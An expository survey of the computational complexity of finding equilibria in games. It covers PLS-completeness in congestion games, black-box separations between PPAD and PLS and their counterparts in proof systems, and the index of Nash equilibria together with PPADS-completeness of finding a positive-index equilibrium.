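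One such algorithm sends the drivers one at a time along the lowest-cost route and allows later drivers to undo earlier choices. In the five-road network, suppose the first driver takes SXYT at a cost of 4, and the second takes SXT at a cost of 5. The lowest-cost way to add the third is to go from S to Y for 4, cancel the first driver's trip from X to Y, which lowers the total by 1, and go from X to T for 3. This adds 6 and brings the total to 15, the minimum of Φ. The first driver now goes from X to T, and the third takes the road from Y to T, which gives the equilibrium in the table.

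This method finds a global minimum of the potential, although an equilibrium only has to be a local minimum. It doesn't extend to drivers with different origins or destinations, because finding a minimum-cost flow in whole units is then NP-hard in general. The trick of adding resources doesn't show that symmetric networks are hard. If we connected one common origin to every driver's old origin, and every old destination to one common destination, by roads with room for one driver each, a driver who entered at one old origin could still leave at another driver's old destination.

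For networks with several origins and destinations, Fabrikant and colleagues proved PLS-completeness by turning the clause game into a road network. Each player has two intended routes, one through the roads for the "true" resources and one through the roads for the "false" ones. But routes that share a clause meet there, so a driver could turn onto part of another player's route. The proof sets the delays on the connecting roads so that a player's two intended routes are always the best ones. Checking this requires going through the details of Schäffer and Yannakakis's construction, one of the most intricate reductions then known.

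Heiner Ackermann, Heiko Röglin and Berthold Vöcking later gave a reduction that works even when delays are linear in the number of users. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, in the same games is complete for CLS, the class of problems that lie in both PPAD and PLS.

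The difficulty also depends on drivers being indivisible. If each driver is a negligible share of the traffic, the sums in Φ become integrals, and minimizing Φ is a convex optimization problem. Fabrikant and colleagues use this to find an approximate equilibrium quickly, even with many origins and destinations, as long as no delay changes too steeply.

### Every local search problem as a game

FLIP can be written as a game in which each player chooses one bit of the circuit's input and every player's payoff is the number the circuit outputs. That number is an exact potential, and the pure equilibria are the solutions of FLIP. Since every problem in PLS reduces to FLIP, every one also reduces to finding a pure equilibrium in a game where all players have the same payoff.

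Fabrikant and colleagues prove a closer correspondence, in which every instance of every problem in PLS has an ordinal potential game with polynomially many players, and the game's pure equilibria are exactly the local optima of that instance. A step of local search can change many positions of a solution at once, but players in a game move one at a time. In their proof, which they only sketch, each player controls one position, and each step becomes a chain of improving moves that a lead player begins and the others complete.

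Their model is the party affiliation game. Each player joins one of two parties, and every pair of players has a weight, positive for friends and negative for enemies. A player adds up their weights with the other members of their own party and, separately, their weights with the members of the other party. They earn 1 if their own party's total is larger, −1 if it is smaller and 0 if the two are equal. Each improving move raises the total weight of all pairs in the same party. The mover always gains 2, but this total can rise by any positive amount, so it is an ordinal potential and not an exact one.

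Every game with an ordinal potential has the same pure equilibria as some congestion game. If we replace each player's payoff with the ordinal potential, the improving moves stay the same and the new game has an exact potential, so by Monderer and Shapley's theorem it is a congestion game. Fabrikant and colleagues call this theorem "devastating" because it limits exact potentials to congestion games, and they present ordinal potentials as a way around it. But the equivalent congestion game may need a resource for every profile, so ordinal potentials add only shorter descriptions, which matter for complexity but not for existence.

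Finding something weaker than an equilibrium isn't necessarily easier. Ahunbay and colleagues look for a profile in which no player makes a worst response, an action that earns strictly less than all of that player's other actions. With two actions each, avoiding the worst response is the same as choosing the best one, and finding a pure equilibrium of a two-action potential game is already PLS-complete. They prove that the problem is PLS-complete for every fixed number of actions, even though avoiding the worst of ten actions seems a much weaker requirement than choosing the best.

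The reduction by Ahunbay and colleagues replaces each player of a two-action game with a group of players who have m actions each. A fixed rule turns the group's actions into one action of the original player, and everyone in the group earns what that player would earn. The rule ensures that at least one member could always switch the original player's action by changing to any other action. If the original player could gain by switching, that member would earn more from every other action and so would be making a worst response. A profile without worst responses therefore gives a pure equilibrium of the original game. They prove that such a rule exists by showing that a random one works with positive probability if the group is large enough. For m = 3, 144 players are enough.

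### Games with no pure equilibrium

Without a potential, a game may have no pure equilibrium, and deciding whether it has one is NP-complete for games whose payoffs are given by short programs. Ahunbay and colleagues prove this with a reduction that turns a logical formula into a game. When each player has two actions, the game is built from copies of matching pennies, with one pair of players for each variable in the formula. One player in each pair earns 1 if their actions match, and the other earns 1 if they differ. Every player in the game also earns 3 if the two players in each pair agree and the values they agree on make the formula true.

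If some setting makes the formula true, the profile in which every pair plays that setting is a pure equilibrium, because any player who deviates loses the payoff of 3 and can gain at most 1. At every other profile, one player in each pair earns nothing and would gain by switching. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium if and only if the formula is satisfiable. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no player can earn the 3, and the only equilibrium is for every player to mix evenly.

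## Can either argument be turned into the other?

End-of-Line and ITER both ask for a special node in a graph of about 2ⁿ nodes described by short programs. In both, the obvious method is to follow the arrows from a known start until they stop. If each problem reduced to the other, PPAD and PLS would be the same class. Nobody has found a reduction in either direction, and reductions of the usual kind do not exist.

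### Lines and merging paths

| | End-of-Line (PPAD) | ITER (PLS) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows into a node | at most one | any number |
| Finding the previous node | run P | no fast way known |
| A number that rises along every arrow | none given | the node's own name |
| Cycles | possible | impossible |
| Solutions | any end, or any beginning except the known one | any node whose arrow leads to a sink |

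To reduce End-of-Line to ITER, we need to give each node a number that rises along every arrow. On the line from the known start, we can use the distance from the start. This works mathematically, and we can even use it to derive the parity lemma from the lemma about sinks. Because the distance rises along the line, the line has no cycle and must have a sink, which is its end. But a reduction has to compute any given node's number quickly, and the only general way to find a node's distance from the start is to follow the line to that node, which can take about 2ⁿ steps.

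We could attach a counter to each node instead. The nodes of the new graph are pairs (v, k), and an arrow leads from (v, k) to (S(v), k + 1) whenever v has an arrow out. The counter rises along every arrow, and the path from (s, 0) stops exactly where the line from s ends. But the counter needs a maximum, and every path that reaches it stops there. In the eight-node graph from the End-of-Line example, node 2 lies on a cycle with node 4. If the counter stops at 7, the pair (2, 7) is a sink of the new graph, although node 2 isn't the end of a line. To exclude this pair, we would have to check whether node 2 really is seven steps from the start, which again requires following the line step by step.

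The opposite reduction needs a program that finds the previous node. Suppose the arrows of an ITER graph are 1 → 3, 2 → 3, 3 → 4 and 4 → 7, so that the only solution is 4. To find the nodes that lead to 3, we have to run C on every smaller number, and for a node in a large graph there may be nearly 2ⁿ smaller numbers. Even a complete list of arrows wouldn't be enough. Node 2 has one arrow out and none in, and node 3 has two in and one out. Both are unbalanced, so a search for a second unbalanced node could return either, and neither has an arrow to the sink, 7.

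If we keep only one arrow into node 3, we may drop the one on the path from 1, and that path then ends in the wrong place. Naming each node by the whole path from 1 to it would make the previous node easy to find, but the names would be exponentially long.

### Black-box reductions

A cleverer translation might still succeed. Nobody can expect to rule that out completely at present, because a proof that PPAD and PLS differ would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a computer could solve every total search problem quickly by working out a solution one digit at a time, so both classes would consist of exactly the easy problems.

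Researchers can rule out black-box reductions between PPAD and PLS, which may run the programs in the instance but may not read their code. The reduction from Sperner's problem to End-of-Line is black-box, because it only looks up the colours of certain points. To find one arrow of the new graph, a black-box reduction may run the old programs only polynomially many times, although the old graph has 2ⁿ nodes. We can therefore show that a reduction between the two classes fails by counting runs, without assuming anything about P and NP.

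Beame, Cook and colleagues (1997), in *The Relative Complexity of NP Search Problems*, explain what such a result means for ordinary computation. An oracle is a fixed table of answers, possibly one that no computer could produce, which every program may consult. For classes like these, a black-box reduction between the defining problems exists if and only if one class lies inside the other whatever oracle we add. If there is no such reduction, the inclusion fails for some oracle, and any proof that it holds without oracles must use a method that does not work with that oracle. Jain, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On Pigeonhole Principles and Ramsey in TFNP*, point out that every known technique for placing a problem in one of these classes also works for black boxes. A black-box separation therefore rules out proving the inclusion with any current technique.

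### Why local search cannot find the end of a line

Suppose a black-box reduction translates End-of-Line into ITER. It computes C(y) for each number y with a few runs of S and P, and converts any solution of ITER into a solution of End-of-Line with a few more runs.

We walk through the ITER graph from 1 and write the result of every run on a notepad. After each step we erase everything except the results that determine the current node's arrow. The walk may take exponentially many steps, but the notepad never holds more than a few results.

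An opponent makes up the answers as we go. When we ask for the node before or after v, the opponent names a node that isn't on the notepad, unless the notepad already forces the answer. The known start never gets a predecessor. The graph is huge and the notepad is short, so an unused node is always available, and the notepad never shows an end or a second beginning.

The numbers rise at every step, so the walk must reach a solution of ITER. The reduction then makes a few more runs and outputs a node as its solution of End-of-Line. The opponent can answer these runs, and the runs that check the node, so that the node is neither an end nor a second beginning. The results on the notepad agree with some actual pair of programs S and P, and the reduction gives a wrong answer for that pair. Results erased earlier may contradict those on the notepad, but this does not matter because the last step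 depends only on the results still there.

*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* similarly describes reductions to PLS as query procedures with a small memory, and gives this kind of argument for a problem about pigeonholes. The opponent in Roughgarden's argument defeats only algorithms that make few queries. Here the walk fails even if it makes more queries than the graph has nodes, because its memory is too small.

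Tsuyoshi Morioka proved in 2001 that End-of-Line has no black-box reduction to ITER. Buresh-Oppenheim and Morioka proved more generally, in *Relativized NP search problems and propositional proof systems* (2003), that a search problem has no such reduction if the principle behind it involves no ordering and fails in some infinite structure. The parity lemma involves no ordering and, as noted earlier, fails on an endless line of arrows, so the criterion covers End-of-Line. The opponent behaves as if the graph were infinite, with a new node always available. ITER's principle also fails on the endless line, which has no sink, but it refers to the order of the numbers, so the criterion doesn't apply to it.

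### Why lines cannot replace local search

Buresh-Oppenheim and Morioka also proved the other direction by showing that ITER has no black-box reduction even to the undirected problem that defines PPA, a class that contains PPAD. So relative to suitable oracles, neither PPAD nor PLS contains the other. Beame and colleagues had separated PPAD, PPADS, PPA and PPP from one another but had not dealt with PLS.

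PPP is the class of the pigeonhole principle. Its defining problem gives a program that assigns each pigeon to a hole, with one more pigeon than there are holes, and asks for two pigeons in the same hole. Beame and colleagues describe a simple reduction showing that PPP contains PPAD. Every node is a pigeon, and every node except the known start is a hole. We put each node in the hole of its successor, and each isolated node in its own hole. An end has no successor, so we send it to the start, which is not a hole. This counts as a mistake and hence as a solution. Since no two arrows lead to the same node, no two pigeons share a hole, and the only solutions are ends. The reduction fails on a graph with merging paths, because every merge puts two pigeons in one hole even if there is no end nearby.

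Whether PLS lies inside PPP was the last open question about the five original classes. Buresh-Oppenheim and Morioka had ruled out only reductions that preserve the number of solutions. Göös, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Separations in Proof Complexity and TFNP*, proved that no black-box reduction from PLS to PPP exists. Since PPP contains PPADS, local search also has no black-box reduction to the version of End-of-Line in which only ends count as solutions.

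Later results extend this to stronger counting principles. Jain and colleagues consider problems in which more than (t − 1)N pigeons go into N holes and the task is to find t pigeons in the same hole, where t can grow with the input length. PLS does not reduce to these problems either. *On the Complexity of Modulo-q Arguments and the Chevalley-Warning Theorem* (2019) lists an oracle separation of PLS from the classes that generalize PPA by counting modulo a prime p instead of modulo 2.

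### The matching proof systems

The separations have a counterpart in logic. We can write any of these black-box problems as a long formula that would be true only if the problem had no solution. For End-of-Line, the formula would be true only if no node were an end or a second beginning. The formula can't be true, and refuting it proves that a solution always exists. Solving the search problem means finding a false part of the formula, given truth values for its variables.

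Logicians study several systems for refuting such formulas, and three of them match classes that matter here:

| Class | Proof system | How a refutation reaches a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| PLS | Resolution | It infers "C or D" from "C or x" and "D or not x", until it reaches a clause with nothing in it. |
| PPAD | Nullstellensatz with unary coefficients | It turns the claims into polynomial equations, multiplies them by polynomials and adds them up to get 1 = 0. |
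| PPADS | Sherali–Adams with unary coefficients | It works like Nullstellensatz but may end with 1 + J = 0, where J is a sum of terms that can't be negative. |

"Unary" means that a coefficient of 1,000 adds 1,000 to the length of the refutation. A problem has a black-box reduction to one of these classes exactly when its formula has a small refutation in the matching system. Here "small" means that the size may be exponential in the length of a node's name, but each clause or term may involve only polynomially many variables. The match between PLS and Resolution was already known, and Göös and colleagues proved the other two.

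A small example shows why Resolution belongs with local search. Take the clauses "x", "not x or y" and "not y" as lines 1 to 3. Lines 1 and 2 give "y" as line 4, and lines 3 and 4 give the empty clause as line 5. Suppose x is true and y is false. The search starts at line 5, which is false, so at least one of the lines it came from must also be false. Line 3 is true and line 4 is false, so the search moves to line 4. Line 4 came from lines 1 and 2, and line 2 is false. Line 2 is an original clause, so the search ends there. The line number falls at every step and serves as the potential, and paths can merge where several lines are derived from the same earlier line. *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (Fleming, Grosser and colleagues, 2026) builds ITER instances from Resolution proofs in this way.

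Nullstellensatz proves the parity lemma by adding up equations. Consider a graph with a start s and two other nodes, a and b. Let x_uv be 1 if there is an arrow from u to v, and 0 otherwise. If the only unbalanced node is s, then

- x_sa + x_sb − 1 = 0, because s has one arrow out,
- x_sa + x_ba − x_ab = 0, because a is balanced, and
- x_sb + x_ab − x_ba = 0, because b is balanced.

Adding the equations for a and b and subtracting the one for s gives 1 = 0. The arrows cancel because each one appears in the sum once for its head and once, with the opposite sign, for its tail. In PPADS, a or b may also be a beginning. Each of their equations then has an extra term that is 1 if the node is a beginning and 0 otherwise, and the sum becomes 1 + J = 0, where J is the number of extra beginnings.

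Merging paths spoil the cancellation. Suppose that a PLS graph has N rows of N nodes and every arrow leads to the next row. Let aᵢ be the number of nodes in row i that have an arrow out. If there were no solution, each of these nodes would lead to another such node, and up to N of them could lead to the same one. So aᵢ would be at most N × aᵢ₊₁, and therefore

1 ≤ a₁ ≤ N × a₂ ≤ N² × a₃ ≤ … ≤ Nᴺ⁻¹ × a_N = 0.

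This counting proof is valid, but its coefficients are enormous. If the arrows formed lines, each node would have at most one arrow pointing to it, and each factor of N would be 1.

Göös and colleagues proved that some formulas have Resolution refutations with clauses of constant length, but every low-degree Sherali–Adams refutation of them needs exponentially large coefficients. Their proof shows that 1 + J must be at least 1.5 on some graph, then combines many copies of that graph to make the value exponentially large. If large coefficients add little to a proof's measured size, Sherali–Adams can simulate any Resolution proof, so the separation of PLS from PPADS depends on counting the size of the coefficients. The separation of PLS from PPAD doesn't depend on this, because low-degree Nullstellensatz proofs can't simulate Resolution even with arbitrarily large coefficients.

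The match makes precise the claim that the two existence arguments are different kinds of proof. Some facts have small proofs in Resolution, which derives clauses from other clauses, but not in unary Nullstellensatz, which adds up signed terms. For other facts the reverse is true. Göös and colleagues prove that a formula has small refutations in both systems if and only if it has a small one in a restricted form of Resolution whose rules also run backwards. Their proof uses the theorem that every problem in both PPAD and PLS reduces to a version of End-of-Line in which each node also has a number that increases along every arrow. They see no way to prove the result by logic alone.

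The kind of proof needed to show that a problem always has a solution doesn't determine how hard the problem is to solve. Fleming and colleagues give an example whose input is a formula, truth values for its variables and an alleged refutation of the formula. The task is to find a clause that the truth values make false or an error in the refutation, which a computer can do easily by checking each clause and each line of the refutation. But proving that a solution always exists means proving that the refutation system never refutes a satisfiable formula. If we allow only reductions that Extended Frege, a standard logical system, can prove correct, then for a suitable refutation system the problems that reduce to this easy problem are exactly those that reduce to ITER.

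### Random oracles

The oracles in these separations can be built to defeat every reduction. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* replaces them with a table of random answers, a common model of an ideal cryptographic function. Relative to this table, PPAD is hard on average, meaning that a fast program can produce End-of-Line instances that any solver making polynomially many queries has only a negligible probability of solving. Earlier work had proved the same for PLS, and together the two results show that problems belonging to both classes can also be hard on average.

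The construction is another signed count. Its input gives each of many points a random label from 1 to r or leaves it blank, and the problem also specifies a large family of sets of points. For each set, multiply together the numbers 1 − mᵢ for i from 1 to r, where mᵢ is the number of points in the set with label i. The product is 0 exactly when some label occurs once in the set. Each set has a fixed sign, chosen so that the signed products always add up to 0. In one set all the points are blank, so its product is 1. The other signed products therefore add up to 1 or −1, and at least one of them isn't 0. A solution is any of these other sets with a nonzero product. Solutions are hard to find because a few queries reveal only a small part of almost every set.

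The paper separates fewer classes than the results for specially built oracles do. It shows that PPA does not reduce to PLS if the oracle supplies all the reduction's randomness, but the case of reductions that toss coins in private remains open. Whether PPAD reduces to PLS also remains open, because a problem that is in PPA but not in PLS may lie outside PPAD.

### What remains open for Nash's theorem

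Black-box results imply little about finding equilibria, because a reduction can read the whole input, which is a payoff table. The PPAD-completeness theorem doesn't carry the separations over to games either. Its reduction uses gadgets to simulate the circuits S and P gate by gate, so it needs their code. If S and P can also query an oracle, no gadget simulates that step, and the proof that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete fails. Fleming and colleagues note that their correspondence with proof systems doesn't cover problems such as Nash equilibrium, and call the connection between the two settings for these problems "far from clear".

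There may therefore still be a fast program that converts every payoff table into a local search problem whose solutions give equilibria. The nodes of that problem would not have to be profiles, and its potential would not have to rise with the players' improving moves. Matching pennies has no potential function, but finding its equilibrium is in PLS, as is every total search problem that a fast algorithm solves. For some games, no dynamic both has a Lyapunov function and stops only at equilibria, but this does not rule out such a program, because a local search need not follow any dynamic of the game. If the program existed, PPAD would be contained in PLS, and Nash's theorem would follow from the lemma about sinks through a fast translation.

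Li, Li and Ren (2024), in *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds*, read the PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibrium as showing that proofs of Nash's theorem can't avoid arguments like Brouwer's. That is true in the sense that any proof of the theorem also yields the parity lemma, but it leaves open whether the lemma about sinks could yield the parity lemma efficiently. The paper also cites a theorem of Samuel Buss and Jan Krajíček about T¹₂, a weak theory of arithmetic that allows induction only over properties with short proofs. If T¹₂ proves that every input of a search problem has a solution, then the problem is in PLS. So if PPAD is not inside PLS, T¹₂ can't prove Nash's theorem even for two players.

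## How many equilibria does each argument promise, and of what kind?

Nash's theorem states only that a game has at least one equilibrium, but the parity argument shows that almost every game has an odd number of them. The potential argument does not show that the number is odd, but it guarantees that at least one equilibrium is pure.

### An odd number

The Lemke–Howson method also proves that a nondegenerate two-player game has an odd number of equilibria. Once the label to drop is chosen, a player can drop it in exactly one way from the artificial point and from each equilibrium, since these points have every label. Each of them is therefore an end of exactly one path, and paths have no other ends. Every path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even, and leaving out the artificial point gives an odd number of equilibria.

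*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* credits the general theorem to Robert Wilson, who published it in 1971. Nondegenerate games have no agreed definition when there are three or more players, but the theorem covers almost all games. The exceptions depend on numerical coincidences among the payoffs.

For an exception, suppose that both players in the coordination game get 0 instead of 1 at (B, B). Then (A, A) is still an equilibrium, and so is (B, B), because a player whose opponent always chooses B gets 0 either way. There is no mixed equilibrium, because A gives a higher payoff than B whenever the opponent sometimes chooses A, so the game has exactly two equilibria. It is degenerate, since "always B" uses one action and has two pure best replies.

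Now let the payoff at (B, B) be a small number t. If t is positive, there are three equilibria, and in the mixed one each player chooses A with probability t/(2 + t). As t falls to 0, the mixed equilibrium moves towards (B, B) and merges with it, leaving two equilibria. If t is negative, (A, A) is the only equilibrium. The number of equilibria is therefore odd except at t = 0.

### Which equilibria share a path

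In the original coordination game, dropping the label rA leads from the artificial point to (A, A). The other path for rA starts at (B, B), where the row player's labels are rA and cB and the column player's are cA and rB.

1. The row player gives up rA and keeps cB. This leads to the mix that uses A with probability 1/3, which also has cA.
2. Both players now have cA, so the column player gives it up and keeps rB. This leads to the column player's own mix with probability 1/3, which also has rA.

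All four labels are back, and the path has reached the mixed equilibrium. Other labels can pair the ends differently:

| Dropped label | Path from the artificial point | Other path |
|---|---|---|
| rA or cA | ends at (A, A) | connects (B, B) and the mixed equilibrium |
| rB or cB | ends at (B, B) | connects (A, A) and the mixed equilibrium |

We can reach all three equilibria from the artificial point by switching labels, but this doesn't work in every game. Von Stengel describes a game of Wilson's with three actions per player in which every path from the artificial point ends at the same equilibrium, and the other two equilibria connect only to each other.

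### The index

The mixed equilibrium never shares a path with the artificial point. Lloyd Shapley explained this in 1974 by giving every equilibrium of a nondegenerate two-player game a sign, its index. In such a game, both players use the same number k of actions at an equilibrium. To find the index:

- Add a constant to each player's payoffs so that they are all positive, which doesn't change the equilibria.
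- Reduce each player's payoff table to the k rows and k columns in use.
- Multiply the determinants of the two reduced tables. The index is the sign of the product if k is odd, and the opposite sign if k is even.

At a pure equilibrium, each reduced table is a single positive number, so the index is +1. For the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, adding 1 to the payoffs gives both players the table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). Its determinant is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, the product is 25, and k is even, so the index is −1.

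A mixed equilibrium can also have index +1. In matching pennies, adding 2 to every payoff gives the row player's table rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the column player's table rows (1, 3) and (3, 1). The determinants are 8 and −8, so their product is negative. Since k is even, the index is +1.

Shapley proved that the two ends of every path have opposite signs if the artificial point counts as −1. The signs of all the ends therefore add up to 0, so the signs of the equilibria add up to +1. The coordination game's three equilibria have signs +1, +1 and −1, and the one equilibrium of matching pennies has sign +1.

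Von Stengel's proof follows a determinant along the path. A player has the label rA either because the row player doesn't use A or because A is a best reply for the row player, and each of these is a linear constraint that holds with equality. At each point of the path, we list the current constraints in the order of their labels and take the determinant of their coefficients. Each move replaces one constraint with another, which flips the sign. If the new constraint has a duplicate label, we swap it with the old constraint that has that label, which flips the sign back. The last move brings in the missing label, so the new constraint is already in its proper place and needs no swap. The sign at the end is therefore the opposite of the sign at the start.

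These are the stages on the path from the artificial point to (A, A):

| Stage | Place rA | Place rB | Place cA | Place cB | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| artificial point | row doesn't use A | row doesn't use B | column doesn't use A | column doesn't use B | + |
| row moves to A | A is best for column | row doesn't use B | column doesn't use A | column doesn't use B | − |
| swap | column doesn't use A | row doesn't use B | A is best for column | column doesn't use B | + |
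| column moves to A | A is best for row | row doesn't use B | A is best for column | column doesn't use B | − |

(When the number of labels is even, as here, the index is the opposite of this sign, so the artificial point gets −1 and (A, A) gets +1.)

The same calculation shows which way a path runs without knowing where it started. If every path runs from its −1 end to its +1 end, the artificial point is the known start of an End-of-Line graph. Equilibria of index −1 are the other starts, and equilibria of index +1 are the ends.

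### Pure equilibria and the saddle between them

The potential argument covers only pure profiles. In the coordination game, the potential is 2 at (A, A), 1 at (B, B) and 0 at the other two profiles, so improving moves stop at (A, A) or (B, B). The lemma about sinks guarantees at least one such profile, but the number can be odd or even, since a graph without cycles can have any positive number of sinks. For example, if players could coordinate on any of n letters, there would be n pure equilibria.

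To see where the mixed equilibrium fits, we can extend the potential to mixed profiles by taking averages. If the players choose A with probabilities p and q, the average potential is

F(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

At the mixed equilibrium, p = q = 1/3 and F = 2/3. If only one player changes their probability, F stays at 2/3. If both raise theirs by t, F becomes 2/3 + 3t², and if one raises it by t while the other lowers it by t, F becomes 2/3 − 3t². The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle point of F. It is still a KKT point because the gradient is zero there. The two pure equilibria are local maxima.

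Something similar happens in every game with an exact potential. Suppose a mixed equilibrium is isolated, meaning that no other equilibrium is close by. If a player who mixes shifts their probabilities slightly among the actions they already use, the average potential doesn't change, because those actions earn the same. The new profile isn't an equilibrium, so some player can now gain, and even a small shift towards a better reply raises the potential. Profiles with a higher potential therefore exist arbitrarily close to the mixed equilibrium, so it isn't a local maximum.

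A search for local maxima of the potential finds pure equilibria and misses isolated mixed ones. The parity argument counts both kinds but doesn't guarantee a pure one, since matching pennies has only a mixed equilibrium.

### Pure equilibria require mixed ones

The two arguments combine in a nondegenerate two-player game. Every pure equilibrium has index +1, and the indices of all the equilibria sum to +1, so a game with k pure equilibria has at least k − 1 mixed equilibria with index −1.

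Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), in *A Bound on the Proportion of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Generic Games*, proved that if a generic game with any number of players has 2α + 1 equilibria, at least α of them are mixed. At most α + 1 are therefore pure, so a generic game with k pure equilibria again has at least k − 1 mixed ones. "Generic" excludes games with coincidences among the payoffs.

The game with three drivers on five roads has three pure equilibria. At each one, every driver would do strictly worse on any other route, so all three remain equilibria after a tiny random change to all the payoffs. With probability 1 the changed game is generic, and it must then have at least two mixed equilibria as well. Rosenthal's argument guarantees only that a pure equilibrium exists.

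The index can also be used to find an equilibrium that is easy to miss. Take matching pennies with the added action "edge" (2 each if both players choose it, −2 each if only one does). Its pure equilibrium, (edge, edge), has index +1. Mixing evenly between heads and tails is still an equilibrium, because "edge" would earn −2 against it, and its index is still +1. These add up to 2, but the indices of all the equilibria must sum to 1, so there must be at least one equilibrium with index −1. That equilibrium is the profile in which both players choose each action with probability 1/3, where every action earns −2/3.

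The index, unlike parity, helps to bound the number of equilibria from above. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2024) derives a bound from the corners of a polytope that represents one player's strategies. Equilibria at two corners joined by an edge have opposite index, so equilibria of the same index are at corners with no edges between them. Half of the equilibria, counting the artificial one, have each index, so the total is at most twice the largest number of corners with no edges between them.

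If two players each choose one of three letters and earn 1 for matching, the polytope is a cube. At most four of its eight corners can be chosen so that no two share an edge, so there are at most eight equilibria, or seven without the artificial one. The game has exactly seven, of which three are pure, three mix two letters and one mixes all three. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* gives a maximum of n + 1 for a nondegenerate game with two actions for one player and an even number n for the other. A nondegenerate game in which each player has two actions therefore has either one equilibrium or three.

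### What index +1 means for choosing an equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, game theorists look for reasons to expect some rather than others. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* collects several results in which an equilibrium's index gives such a reason.

Stefano DeMichelis and Fabrizio Germano proved in 2000 that, for a broad family of dynamics, an isolated equilibrium must have index +1 if it is asymptotically stable, meaning that play starting nearby stays nearby and approaches it. An equilibrium with index +1 may still not be asymptotically stable under a particular rule. For example, the equilibrium of matching pennies has index +1, but play under Nash's map can circle it forever.

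Another concerns sustainability. An equilibrium is sustainable if we can make it the only equilibrium by adding finitely many actions that are inferior replies at that equilibrium. Srihari Govindan, Rida Laraki and Lucas Pahl proved in 2023 that an isolated equilibrium of a finite game is sustainable exactly when its index is +1. In the coordination game, even the worse of the two pure equilibria passes this test. Give the row player a third action, C:

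| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **C** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |

The row player now never has a reason to choose A, because C earns more than A if the column player sometimes chooses A, and B earns more than A if the column player always chooses B. Against B or C, the column player does better with B. So (B, B) is the only equilibrium, and C earns less than B there.

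Adding inferior actions cannot make the mixed equilibrium unique. Its index depends only on the payoffs of the actions played in it, so the index stays at −1. The indices of all equilibria in the larger game must add up to +1, so that game must have other equilibria.

The index rules out the mixed equilibrium but doesn't distinguish between (A, A) and (B, B). One way to select between them is to follow quantal response equilibria, in which players make mistakes but choose better actions more often. When payoffs have no influence, every player mixes evenly. As the influence of payoffs grows, the equilibrium traces a curve that, for almost every game, leads to a Nash equilibrium with index +1. In the coordination game, A earns more than B against an even mix, so the curve leads to (A, A).

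### Finding an equilibrium of index +1

Any equilibrium, including one of index −1, solves the PPAD-complete search problem for two players. In September 2026, *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* showed that for nondegenerate games, requiring index +1 makes the problem complete for PPADS, the version of PPAD in which only the end of a line counts as a solution.

Membership follows from the direction of the paths. In the End-of-Line graph of the Lemke–Howson method, the ends are exactly the equilibria of index +1, so any end solves the problem.

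The other direction needs a new reduction. Earlier reductions only had to recover an end or a beginning from any equilibrium, so they could create extra equilibria or merge several, whatever their signs. The new reduction first draws the graph in a square. Node u is at the point (3u, 3u), and an arrow from u to v runs along a row and then along a column, with Chen and Deng's reconnections wherever two routes cross. A colouring of the grid then defines a function with one fixed point of index +1 at every end and one of index −1 at every beginning except the known start.

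The next step is to compute this function exactly. Brittle comparators can misread the digits of a coordinate, and the averaging that Daskalakis and colleagues used to correct this leaves a small error that could hide the sign. The new circuit sorts the grid points into nine groups by the remainders of their coordinates after division by 3. The function's value at any position is a weighted average over nearby grid points, and at most one point from each group has a positive weight. For each group, the circuit misreads digits only where that group's weight is zero, so these errors don't affect the result.

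Imitation games then turn the fixed points into equilibria. This preserves the sign of a determinant at every stage, and a tiny change to the payoffs makes the game nondegenerate. One example has eight nodes and the lines 0 → 3 → 1 and 4 → 2 → 5, where node 0 is the known start. The resulting game has exactly three equilibria. The ends 1 and 5 each give an equilibrium of index +1, and the other start, 4, gives one of index −1. The coordination game also has two equilibria of index +1 and one of index −1.

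Every problem in PPAD is also in PPADS, and nobody knows whether the reverse holds, so requiring an equilibrium of index +1 may make the search harder. The search remains easy in games with a pure equilibrium, because a pure equilibrium always has index +1 and is easy to find in a payoff table. Any hard instances must therefore be games whose equilibria are all mixed, and the potential argument does not apply to them.

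The theorem assumes that the input is nondegenerate, because a degenerate game can have equilibria without an index. Checking this assumption is coNP-complete. The problem remains PPADS-complete for arbitrary two-player games if we also accept nonregular equilibria, such as those in which some unused action is a best reply. For example, (B, B) would be an acceptable answer in the version of the coordination game that pays 0 there, since A is an unused best reply. Daskalakis asked in 2019 for a natural PPADS-complete problem whose input contains no circuit or Turing machine, and in both versions of this problem the input is just two payoff tables.

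After a small adjustment for isolated nodes, the reduction also preserves the number of solutions, since each end or second beginning corresponds to exactly one equilibrium. This answers a question that Chen, Deng and Teng left open. *The Complexity of Computing a Unique Nash Equilibrium*, by Abheek Ghosh, Paul Goldberg and Alexandros Hollender (accepted at FOCS 2026), had answered it earlier and independently. A graph with a single line, and perhaps some cycles, gives a game with a single equilibrium, so finding an equilibrium known to be unique is at least as hard as finding the end of the only line in a graph.

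## What happens in games to which both arguments apply?

Rosenthal's argument shows that every potential game has a pure equilibrium, and Nash's theorem shows that the same game has an equilibrium that may be mixed. Finding a pure equilibrium can be PLS-complete, as it is in congestion games. Finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, may be easier. This problem is in PLS because a pure equilibrium is still an acceptable answer, and it is in PPAD by Nash's proof. It is therefore unlikely to be complete for either class. If it were PPAD-complete, every problem in PPAD would reduce to it, so PPAD would lie inside PLS, which is hard to believe given the black-box separations.

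### Equilibria as KKT points

As in the coordination game, we can average any exact potential over the players' random draws. If one player changes their mixed strategy, the average potential changes by exactly as much as that player's average payoff, because the two changes are equal for every combination of the other players' actions and averaging preserves this equality. *Continuous Local Search* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2011) extends Rosenthal's potential in this way.

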